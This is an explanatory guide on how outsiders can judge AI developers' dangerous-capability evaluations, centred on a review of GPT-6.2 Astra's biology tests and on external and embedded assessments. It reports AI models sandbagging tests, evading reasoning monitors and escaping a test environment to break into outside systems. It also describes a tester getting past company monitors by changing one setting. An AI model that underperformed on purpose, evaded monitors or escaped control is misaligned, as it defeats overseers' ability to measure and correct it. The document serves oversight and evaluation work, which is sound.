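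The card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on one group of biology tests also fell slightly. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, suspects that the model recognized the tests and was less inclined to do well. He points out that one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology, though SecureBio's results were mixed and two experts thought the model weak at devising threats. His explanation is possible, but differences between the tests, refusals or chance could produce the same pattern, and the published scores can't settle which is right.

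An outsider can still look for inconsistent scores. A model's related abilities are usually at similar levels, so one that is excellent at ordinary molecular biology should not do very badly on closely related questions about viruses. Mowshowitz thinks such comparisons are a better defense against sandbagging than tests designed to detect it. They would miss a model that underperformed consistently across a whole subject, but those low scores would be hard to reconcile with what its customers see every day.

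Developers can also account for sandbagging when they set their thresholds. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to minimize the risk of sandbagging in their tests and to include safety margins for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### Signs that someone read the transcripts

To find most of these problems, evaluators have to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during each run, rather than just a table of scores. Few companies publish many transcripts, but a report usually contains clues about whether anyone read them.

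The number of transcripts reviewed is the best clue to how thoroughly a developer checked for sandbagging. Anthropic reports that it sampled 1,000 transcripts, and explains how it chose them, which model read them first and what triggered a human review. "We found no evidence of sandbagging" could describe the same work or a glance at five transcripts. If a model did the first reading, the developer should also report how often that model missed problems that people had found.

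Corrections to the results are another good sign. Anyone who reads hundreds of long transcripts will almost certainly find a broken task, a strange failure or a success that shouldn't count. A report that describes a few of these, and gives the score before and after the correction, is more believable than one in which every run went smoothly. A long list of failures without causes suggests that nobody investigated them.

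Finally, a reader can compare the number and length of the runs with the time the evaluators had to read them. METR needs at least one to two weeks to review about 1,000 runs, even with automated help. AISI had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A team with three days, a thousand long runs and no automated monitor can't have read more than a small fraction of them.

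## Do a short review from public documents

A reader who has learned these checks can apply them to one part of a report in an evening. The result is a shallow review, a short assessment in which an outsider uses public documents to judge an eval suite. The reviewer doesn't run the tests or see most of the tasks, and gives each test a verdict of a few words or a sentence.

### Stein-Perlman's notes of 2024

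Stein-Perlman published an early example in September 2024. Most of *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* is about what developers should do, but an appendix goes through the tests of four developers. These are some of the verdicts:

| Developer | Cybersecurity | Biology and related threats | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "seems reasonable" | Knowledge tests, still in development | "seems reasonable" |
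| OpenAI | "seems reasonable" | "I don't know" (study with experts and novices); "insufficient detail to assess" (automated tests) | Mostly ordinary coding tasks, details unclear |
| Anthropic | "seems good" (public puzzles); "seems reasonable; insufficient detail to assess" (finding and exploiting flaws) | "seems reasonable; insufficient detail to assess" | "tasks seem good" |
| Meta | "I don't know" (uplift study) | Few details, no results | None listed |

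Comparing all four developers in one subject area is more informative than reading one developer's results across areas. Stein-Perlman could form a view of most of the cyber tests, partly because some of the puzzles were public. In biology he gave none of the four a clear endorsement. Someone who had read only one company's report might have blamed that company for a problem that all four shared.

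His most useful verdicts include a reason, which gives readers an argument they can dispute, unlike a bare "seems reasonable". For example, OpenAI originally tested persuasion by measuring whether a model could shift Americans' political opinions, which he considered a relatively implausible route to serious harm. He preferred Google DeepMind's tests, in which the model tried to talk people into giving money or following a suspicious link.

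Stein-Perlman called his notes "very nonexhaustive, shallow" and "generally of limited insight", because he had read the companies' reports without looking at particular tasks. He ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI and Anthropic close behind, and Meta much further back. But he endorsed the ranking only weakly, and it mostly reflects practices such as whether a developer publishes its methods. He thought one good eval was better than many bad ones, and said he hadn't worked out which evals were good. He wrote the appendix because it annoyed him that companies kept publishing evals and "nobody figures out whether the evals are good", or at least nobody told him. He hoped it would inspire someone to write a better version.

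Two of his statements about Anthropic were wrong. He credited the company with letting models reason step by step during tests, partly because of conversations with its staff, but Anthropic later said that some of its evaluations had lacked this. He also accused it of ignoring a threshold in its own safety policy, then withdrew the accusation in October after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and didn't contain the commitment he had read into it. Both times he had inferred something that wasn't stated outright in the documents, and a quick reader should be especially careful about such inferences.

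### A procedure for one evening

The short review below takes about three hours for one danger in a long system card. The times are rough estimates, and a first attempt will take longer.

1. Choose one danger (10 minutes). Pick one on which the company makes a reassuring claim. If the company already concedes that the model has the dangerous ability, there is no inability claim to check.
2. Write down the claim in a form that evidence could disprove (20 minutes). Include who the attacker is and whether the safeguards are on.
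3. List the tests that carry the claim (45 minutes). For each one, copy the number of questions, the score, the baseline, the threshold and the page number. Finish the list before judging any of the scores, so that a striking result can't influence which tests go on it.
4. Mark each test as adequate, weak or impossible to assess, and give the reason in a sentence (60 minutes).
5. Compare one score with an outside result for the same model (30 minutes).
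6. Write the verdict, the reviewer's confidence in it and what would change it (15 minutes).

A test is "adequate" if it gives the claim real support, assuming the published result is correct. It is "weak" if the reader understands it well enough to see that it gives little support. It is "impossible to assess" if the reader would need a missing detail to decide between the other two marks. Keeping the last two marks separate matters because "weak" is a criticism of the test, while "impossible to assess" is usually a criticism of the reporting.

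A full STREAM grading covers more details of each test and takes much longer, so it makes sense to do the short review first and save the full grading for the one or two tests that the verdict depends on.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: the claim

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Biology is a better choice for a review of Astra than cybersecurity, where OpenAI concedes that the model has reached Critical, the higher of the two thresholds in its policy. OpenAI rates the model High in biology and chemistry, which implies that it is below Critical there.

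The Critical threshold is about help for experts, so the implied claim is that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, would not enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

OpenAI doesn't expect this to remain true indefinitely. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, the company writes that it is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology, and is developing four scenarios to inform its threat modeling and safeguards. So when OpenAI released this model, it was still working out in detail how an expert might misuse one that crosses that threshold. A reviewer should check whether the existing tests resemble any route an expert would take.

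### GPT-6.2 Astra: the tests

OpenAI makes the third step easier than usual by sorting its biology tests under separate headings. One group assesses High, another assesses Critical, and the rest are "additional informational assessments". Formally, the claim that the model is below Critical is based on the Critical group. The model is already at High, so a lower score on the High tests is weak evidence for that claim.

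Mowshowitz reports that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. The two models therefore seem similarly capable, but both could be below the threshold or both above it. To tell which, a reviewer has to add each Critical test's score to the list, along with any threshold OpenAI set for it and the reason for that threshold.

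A related document can help with unfamiliar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) covers a sister model for life-science research and lists eight biological tests. Four cover protocols, troubleshooting, biorisk knowledge and virology. The other four require predictions or analysis involving proteins, viruses and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which seems closer to an expert's work on something new. If the specialist model scored much higher than Astra on the same test, that would suggest extra training could bring out more of Astra's ability too.

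Outsiders carried out some of the remaining assessments, and several are new. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four assessments from the card's 16 pages on biology and quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. The table shows how well each of these four, and SecureBio's virology test, supports the claim that the model is below Critical.

| Evidence | What it involved | Mark | Reason |
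|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Predicting which hypotheses unpublished experiments would support | Weak | Only 21 experimental results |
| EUREKA-Bench | Inventing computational methods for biology | Weak | Far from a physical threat |
| Lab automation, by Sequitur Research | Running weeks of simulated laboratory work | Impossible to assess | No threshold exists yet |
| Threat ideation, by two experts | Asking the model for dangerous new ideas | Weak | Imitated an unskilled attacker |
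| Virology troubleshooting, by SecureBio | Answering hard laboratory questions | Weak | The model far outscored experts |

In Bio-Probe, which OpenAI calls exploratory, a model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. A model that was good at this could save an expert many failed experiments. The 21 results came from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. But 21 is a very small sample. If a model had to answer yes or no and got 14 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 47% to 87%, so it might be no better than chance. Probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no answers, but not enough to make up for so few results. A reader would also want to know how well other biologists predict the same results.

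EUREKA-Bench is another exploratory test, in which the model develops methods for tasks such as predicting protein stability or which bacteria a phage can infect. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy and grades its novelty separately, which is sensible because a method can be highly original but useless. OpenAI argues, in a passage Turner quotes, that scientific creativity could enable dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. That may be right, but a model could fail at these tasks and still help an expert in some other way, so a low score would not rule out much.

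Sequitur's test is closer to practical work. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design a two-stage check of its first findings. It planned the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no human guidance after the start. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, which suits a threat model about experts better than one about a novice in a garage. Mowshowitz notes that Sequitur found large improvements. OpenAI deserves credit for acknowledging that it doesn't yet have a threshold for what would be concerning, but until it chooses one, nobody can say whether the improvements went too far, and the test can't support the claim.

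The expert exercise is decent evidence that the model doesn't readily produce new threats when given little guidance, but much weaker evidence about what it could contribute to an expert's own project. Two leading specialists in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards and concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. But OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner, also says that they used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate the early efforts of an attacker without specialized knowledge. The claim is about what the model could do for an expert, who would supply ideas, correct mistakes and keep trying.

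### GPT-6.2 Astra: the outside check and the verdict

For the fifth step, a reviewer can use SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which came out two weeks after the card.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | About 61% | About 58% | 21.6% for experts |
| Updated version, with fewer shortcuts | About 61% | About 58% | Median expert far lower |
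| Reproducing published biological AI tools | 77.9–106.6% | – | Sometimes beat the published result |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | 69.8% | 72.8% | – |

The virology scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get. On two other sets of difficult biology questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than its predecessor. SecureBio concludes that the changes were mixed, with no distinct jump in biological capabilities.

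A reviewer can compare the virology figure with any in-house score OpenAI gives for a similar test. The four versions of the model that SecureBio tested scored between about 59% and 62%. An in-house score of, say, 45% on the same questions would suggest that the model refused some of them or that the test was poorly set up.

General benchmarks can show how much a model's score depends on the test setup. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a custom harness but only 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. Critics of the launch saw the higher score as inflated. A safety reviewer should be more concerned that the dangerous-capability tests may have used a harness as plain as the standard one, and so understated what the model can do.

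OpenAI's other publications also give some reason for caution. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the new Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reports a gain of 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work at a computer. That gain makes the near-flat results on the biological danger tests look odd, though the tests may measure different skills.

A week after the card, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to five targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, so GPT-6.2 didn't do this alone, and a protein that binds to a target is very far from being a pathogen. Still, GPT-6.2 seems more able to contribute to new biology than the two experts' verdict on its creativity suggests.

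A reasonable verdict from this evidence is that GPT-6.2 Astra is probably below Critical, but that the exploratory and outside tests don't establish this. As a matter of judgment, a reviewer might be about 70% confident of the first part and 90% confident of the second. The main reasons to believe OpenAI are the experts' finding and the lack of a clear jump in SecureBio's results. The reasons for doubt are scores nearly three times those of virologists and large gains in simulated laboratory work.

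The results of OpenAI's own Critical tests could change the 70% a lot. If the model clearly failed tasks that are easier than developing a new threat, and OpenAI had set the thresholds beforehand, 85% or more would be reasonable. If the model met most of those thresholds, OpenAI would need to explain why it didn't treat the model as Critical. A study comparing experts' work on harmless but demanding design problems with and without the model would be even better evidence.

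### Mowshowitz's reading of the same card

Mowshowitz goes through system cards section by section as they come out, quoting passages and responding to them, and tries to skip anything unsurprising. Because he covers the whole document, his post on GPT-6.2 has only a few paragraphs on biology.

On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". He says he would worry more if OpenAI weren't already treating them as Critical in cybersecurity. His conclusion is close to the one above, but this is only mild corroboration because both rely on largely the same evidence.

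Mowshowitz reaches that conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the uneven scores are mainly due to sandbagging, and he sees possible signs of it in Astra's answers to SecureBio and in some of AISI's work. The main weaknesses found in a test-by-test review are instead the missing threshold and the unskilled attacker in the expert exercise, which would remain even if the model had tried its hardest. But if he is right about sandbagging, the 70% is too high, because both main reasons to believe OpenAI depend on the model having tried.

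Reading every card reveals changes that a single review can miss. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI reworded its section on AI self-improvement on launch day. In his paraphrase, it went from something that was coming to something that might someday happen. He also regularly asks why a score fell, and complains that OpenAI shows too little curiosity about such drops. But his format gives readers his judgment with little of the reasoning behind it. A newcomer who wants to disagree has to go back to the card, whereas a table of marks and reasons would show exactly which row to dispute.

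### What has followed from outside readings

Cases in which a developer changed its practice after an outsider criticized a report are easy to find, but showing that the criticism caused the change is much harder. The best evidence is an acknowledgment from the developer. The next best is a change that matches the complaint so closely that another explanation seems unlikely.

| Outside work | What followed | Evidence that one caused the other |
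|---|---|---|
| Righetti's review of the o1-preview tests | Readers could compare most of o3's biology scores with those of experts | The timing, and a close match with his complaint |
| Righetti's reporting checklist | STREAM | Direct, since STREAM grew out of it |
| Google's Naptime experiments | Meta acknowledged that its cyber tests lacked elicitation, but didn't add it | Direct for the acknowledgment |
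| Stein-Perlman's 2024 notes | Anthropic said that some of its evals had lacked basic elicitation | Timing only |
| Stein-Perlman's June 2025 review | OpenAI began to rely on safeguards in biology in July | Weak, since Anthropic had already done so in May |
| Mowshowitz's questions about o1 | No substantive reply before he published | None |

The clearest effects in this table are a new standard and an acknowledgment, and neither shows that a shallow review changed how a developer tested a model. Naptime reran Meta's tests, so it wasn't a shallow review. The new expert baselines are the most promising case of changed practice, but OpenAI may have added them for its own reasons. Developers also talk to government institutes and private evaluators, who may have made the same complaint earlier.

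Change logs could make it easier to trace what prompted a revision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and its change log records later additions. On September 22, OpenAI noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. On September 29, it added an appendix about Dots, its personal agents. Neither entry gives a reason for the change. If developers added a few words, such as "after a reader pointed out an error", outsiders would learn which kinds of criticism work.

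The best-documented recent fix followed a report from an evaluator with private access. SecureBio told OpenAI that an early test version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters off, rarely refused to help evade checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Readers of public documents could not have found this problem before release because the test version wasn't public.

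### The use of "impossible to assess"

A review that repeatedly concludes "impossible to assess" can still be useful if the reviewer names the missing details, because the developer then knows what to publish. In his 2024 notes, Stein-Perlman found too little detail to assess the automated biology tests of o1-preview, which leaves the developer to guess what to add. Righetti examined the same model's tests at length and could specify that the test of tacit knowledge lacked an expert score and sample questions.

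The mark also helps specialists use their time well. A virologist with two hours to spare would waste most of them on a 200-page card. With a table, they could go straight to the Bio-Probe row and consider whether predicting experimental results matters much in weapons work, or write to OpenAI about a threshold for the laboratory simulation.

Repeating the same marks for several companies or several years shows whether reporting is improving. If three developers disclose the number of questions in their virology tests and a fourth doesn't, the fourth will find it hard to argue that secrecy is necessary. If readers still can't assess the lab automation test from OpenAI's next card, they will know that the company has had months to choose a threshold and hasn't published one.

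### Objections to short reviews

Reviewers who haven't seen a test's tasks have little basis for an unqualified favorable verdict. A test can look sensible in a two-sentence description and still have a faulty answer key or a network that nobody could break into. "Adequate" therefore has to mean "adequate if the test works as described". Unfavorable verdicts often depend less on seeing the tasks. For example, a reviewer can criticize Bio-Probe for having only 21 experimental results without seeing any of them.

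A reviewer may also mistake poor writing for poor testing. The separate mark for missing information helps prevent this, but only if the reviewer doesn't use "weak" out of irritation. The reviewer can also send a draft to the company, as Reed and colleagues did with their comparison of three reports. If the company replies that its test had 200 questions but it forgot to report the number, it has improved the public record with little effort.

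Selective examples are a bigger problem, because even an honest reviewer tends to remember the most embarrassing ones. A critic of the GPT-6.2 card could write a damning post about the missing threshold, and a defender could write a reassuring one about the two pandemic experts, without either being inaccurate. Listing every test the claim depends on before reading the scores, and publishing the whole table, including the rows that favor the company, makes selective quoting harder. The choice of company can be selective too. A reviewer who has criticized one developer's biology tests should apply the same marks to a competitor's before suggesting that the first is unusually bad.

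The remaining objection is that outside reviews don't matter because companies will do what they want. Stein-Perlman himself has doubted that eval results affect companies' decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If that account is accurate, internal safety findings can delay a model. But OpenAI doesn't attribute the delay to dangerous-capability scores or to an outsider's reading of them.

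Short reviews probably have little direct influence on releases, since most appear after the model is public. They can still help other decision-makers, such as a journalist about to repeat "the model is below the Critical threshold" as fact, or a legislator considering what to make companies disclose. For them, learning which part of the claim has support is worth three hours of someone's time.

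### Help from AI

A language model can read a 200-page card in minutes, but the best evidence from a related task gives reason to doubt that it could do the whole review. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on 60% is about 10 points either way, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

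Newer models haven't clearly done better. In Sarah Wang's rerun (November 2026), two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below half doesn't necessarily mean the model has systematically bad judgment, but the results show no sign that progress in other areas has carried over to this one.

Filling in a checklist is a different task from choosing the better of two research proposals. To choose between proposals, a model has to predict what experts will value, and the text of the proposals may not settle the question. The answer to a checklist question such as "How many questions did the test contain?" is either in the report or not, and a person can check the model's answer in seconds if it comes with a quotation and a page number. The TASTE results are therefore of little use for judging whether a model can find a sample size, but more relevant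 to whether it should decide if a test measures the danger.

A reviewer could have a language model fill in the checklist with supporting quotations, then check those quotations against the report. If the developer's claim depends on four tests and the checklist has 20 items, the model must give 80 answers. If it gets 95% of them right, about four will be wrong, and the table won't show which. At half a minute each, checking the quotations takes 40 minutes. That is still quicker than finding everything by hand, and it catches invented quotations.

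The reviewer should check "Not in the report" answers most carefully, because they come with no quotation to look up and because a false accusation of secrecy is the most damaging mistake a reviewer can make. A sample size, for example, may be in a footnote, a figure or an appendix. The reviewer should search the document for several likely words and ask a second model, preferably from another company. Using another company's model is also a sensible precaution when the report is about the first model's own developer, because there is evidence that automated graders can favor models from their own family.

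Before trusting any such setup, a reviewer can try it on a report that people have already graded. The 2025 comparison by Reed and colleagues includes three, but the published grades may be in a model's training data, so a newer report that the reviewer has graded by hand is a better test. If the model misses details in that report, the reviewer will know which kinds to look for personally in the next card.

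## Weigh reviews by outsiders who had private access

A reader learns very little from the sentence "An independent evaluator tested the model before release." It would be true even if the evaluator had spent four days on a version that refused most of its questions, or had concluded that the model was dangerous. A useful account covers what the evaluator did, what access it had, what it concluded and who could change the text before publication.

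### What each kind of review can answer

Some evaluators run their own tests, as SecureBio did with its virology questions for GPT-6.2 Astra and Apollo Research did when it looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5. Their scores help a reader judge the developer's elicitation, but they can't show whether the developer ran its tests properly or drew sensible conclusions from them.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a looser kind of testing that OpenAI also uses. Specialists tested their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that never refuse, and scored how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. They may notice problems that no fixed test covers, but their scores are weaker evidence about novices than an experiment would be. The specialists who forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, for example,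 expected AI to help far more than it did.

Other evaluators check the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum separates replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests, from methodology review, in which they examine how the tests work and whether they measure the danger. It also describes holistic review, which examines the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. METR did this for Anthropic's argument about automated research. Document reviewers can find a bad argument or a badly designed test, but may miss a safeguard that works differently than documented.

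In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with much the same access to systems, staff and records as an employee. They can compare what the company says with what it does.

| Kind of review | What it can best answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New tests | Did the developer draw out the model's best performance? | How the developer ran its own tests and reached its decision |
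| Replication | Can the developer's score be trusted? | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Methodology review | Does the test measure the danger, and is the planned elicitation good enough? | Mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test |
| Holistic review | Do the results support the claim? | Whether the results are correct |
| Embedded assessment | What did the company leave out, and do its safeguards work in practice? | Anything outside the agreed scope |

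### The gpt-oss methodology review

The best-documented methodology review concerns gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's researchers tested whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity by trying to do it themselves. OpenAI invited METR and other outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the work, because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That explanation is reasonable, but the reviewers had to take the results on trust.

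According to METR, OpenAI shared an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the tests. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss, so METR assessed the method before OpenAI applied the revised version to gpt-oss. METR later checked the changes against the published paper.

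OpenAI says the process lasted several weeks. The company accepted recommendations only if they concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data. These rules excluded an experiment that would take three months, even if a reviewer believed it was the right one.

METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. It marked six as highly urgent:

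| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Further checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed a version that overstated scores and reran all the models |
| Training data more like that test | Added a relevant data set |
| Plots of scores against computing budget in biology and cybersecurity | Published such a plot for one test |
| A clear account of the attacker's money, skills and data | Defined the threat model in the paper |
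| Results that separate refusals from inability | Published scores for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Clear criteria for the High threshold, and a reason for using ProtocolQA | Gave the reason but not the criteria |

METR was especially interested in ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests where o3 had not beaten experts, so the result could have determined whether a model counted as High.

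OpenAI reported in the model card that it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, and explained why it refused the others. METR counts eight as implemented and one, on the criteria for High, as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. These totals are a crude measure, since METR counts its request for plots as implemented although OpenAI supplied them for only one test. The refusals were concentrated among the recommendations for additional tests. OpenAI carried out only two of those six, compared with five of the seven on elicitation. It also did not adopt the one recommendation on safeguards, a subject that an earlier version of its guidelines had included.

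OpenAI told METR that it decides whether to rate a model High through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. So even a reviewer with confidential drafts and transcripts could not check how OpenAI got from the scores to its decision.

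METR says it did not evaluate gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model and published the result. OpenAI had asked METR whether the justification for the thresholds was clear, not whether it was right. METR's review is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI made a serious attempt to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, but no evidence that METR thought the release was safe.

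Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it made one material edit. Its discussion of the missing criteria had compared the published paper with the earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because the contents of drafts are confidential. Readers can see that METR remained dissatisfied, but not what OpenAI had changed between the draft and the published paper.

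### How limited access weakens a finding of no danger

Limited access, like weak elicitation, matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can examine all of those workings and fine-tune the model.

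| Limit on access | How a dangerous ability could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Only the public version, with safeguards on | Refusals hide what the model can do, and usage limits keep the number of runs small |
| No written reasoning | A refusal or deliberate failure is harder to tell from inability |
| No fine-tuning or view of the internals | Evaluators can't use some of the methods that bring out hidden abilities |
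| No details of the developer's own tests | Evaluators may repeat the developer's blind spots |
| Only a few days | Evaluators can't design new tests, fix broken ones or run them again |

The importance of access time is easy to underestimate. Suppose each attempt at a simulated network attack takes 15 hours, and the company's usage limit allows only one attempt at a time. An evaluator with four days can complete six attempts. If all six fail, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 39%, by the method used earlier for ten failures in a row. An evaluator with 20 business days, or four weeks, can complete 44 attempts, and if all of those fail, the upper bound falls to about 7%.

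Outside evaluators rarely get four weeks with a model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

The taxonomy combines model access and information into three levels. AL1 means black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 means grey-box access with substantial information and might suit a model much more capable than the last. AL3 means white-box access with comprehensive information and might suit a model whose release depends on the outcome. The levels are convenient for contracts and regulation, but a single label can leave out a lot. For example, an evaluator with only black-box access could be given a version that never refuses,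 which may be more useful for a biology test than seeing the internals. A reader should therefore note separately which model version, what information and how many days the evaluator had.

### What reviewers found inside the companies

In spring 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents working inside AI companies might escape human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR also designed a detailed questionnaire for the companies and ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

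METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

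The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but METR found that their quality varied and that a tester could disable or fool them. METR still thought monitoring was likely to work, since the best models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. It based this partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. But a configuration error can unintentionally affect how a model learns to write its reasoning, and a questionnaire would not reveal an error that the company hadn't noticed.

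A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, testing some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. In one case, changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors no longer covered it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Neither readers of a system card nor outsiders testing the model over the internet could have found it.

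However, METR noted that the monitors didn't cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had. Current models can't easily plan such an attack without writing the plan down, so METR thought the monitors would be very hard for them to defeat.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, carried out another embedded assessment at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but agreed to further visits, for a total of six days. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,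 which were often unreliable.

The two embedded assessments are evidence about monitoring and about one incident. Neither examined whether a developer's biology or cyber tests support its claims, so they don't back up a company's biology results.

Companies also choose when to invite such reviews, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to do so when they expect favorable findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to giving embedded reviewers ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive has promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research welcomes such commitments, but cautions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or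 if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Who paid, who chose the scope and who could edit

A technically excellent review can still leave out what the company didn't want the public to read. The Audit Cards format is one way to record the conditions of a review. AEF-1 is more specific. It is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, and it covers access, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose and interpret its tests, transparency, and the handling of sensitive information. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 4, 2025. Several organizations have voluntarily adopted it, including SecureBio, which helped write it.

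In practice, a reader can start with four questions: who paid, who chose the scope, who could edit the text, and whether the evaluator published any disagreement. The answers for the reviews above differ a good deal:

| Review | Who paid | Who chose the scope | Who could change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss | METR took no payment | OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve it and asked for one material cut |
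| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR took no payment | METR designed the questionnaire and tests | METR needed no company's approval, but the public version omits some context without marking each gap |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR took no payment | Limited to one incident | OpenAI could redact private information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| SecureBio's tests before release | Sometimes the developer, to cover costs | SecureBio chooses the methods | The developer can point out confidential information but can't remove bad results |

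Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment for their assessments. METR doesn't, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it does use a significant amount of free computing from those companies. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in established industries. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and says that the compensation never depends on the results. A flat fee is probably less worrying than the hope of being invited back, which affects both paid and unpaid evaluators.

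Control over publication matters more, and the contracts that set it are often private. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts from its own in November 2025. Under these terms, evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and the output of any model version unavailable to the public counted as confidential. A version without refusals normally stays private, so the most informative results about a model's dangerous abilities would seem to remain confidential even after the public version comes out. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its approval to those grounds. Some companies have since published new principles for outside assessments, so later contracts may be better.

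After METR published its report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed its redactions in a comment: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also considered OpenAI's review reasonable because the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That description is worth remembering when a company cites such a report as oversight.

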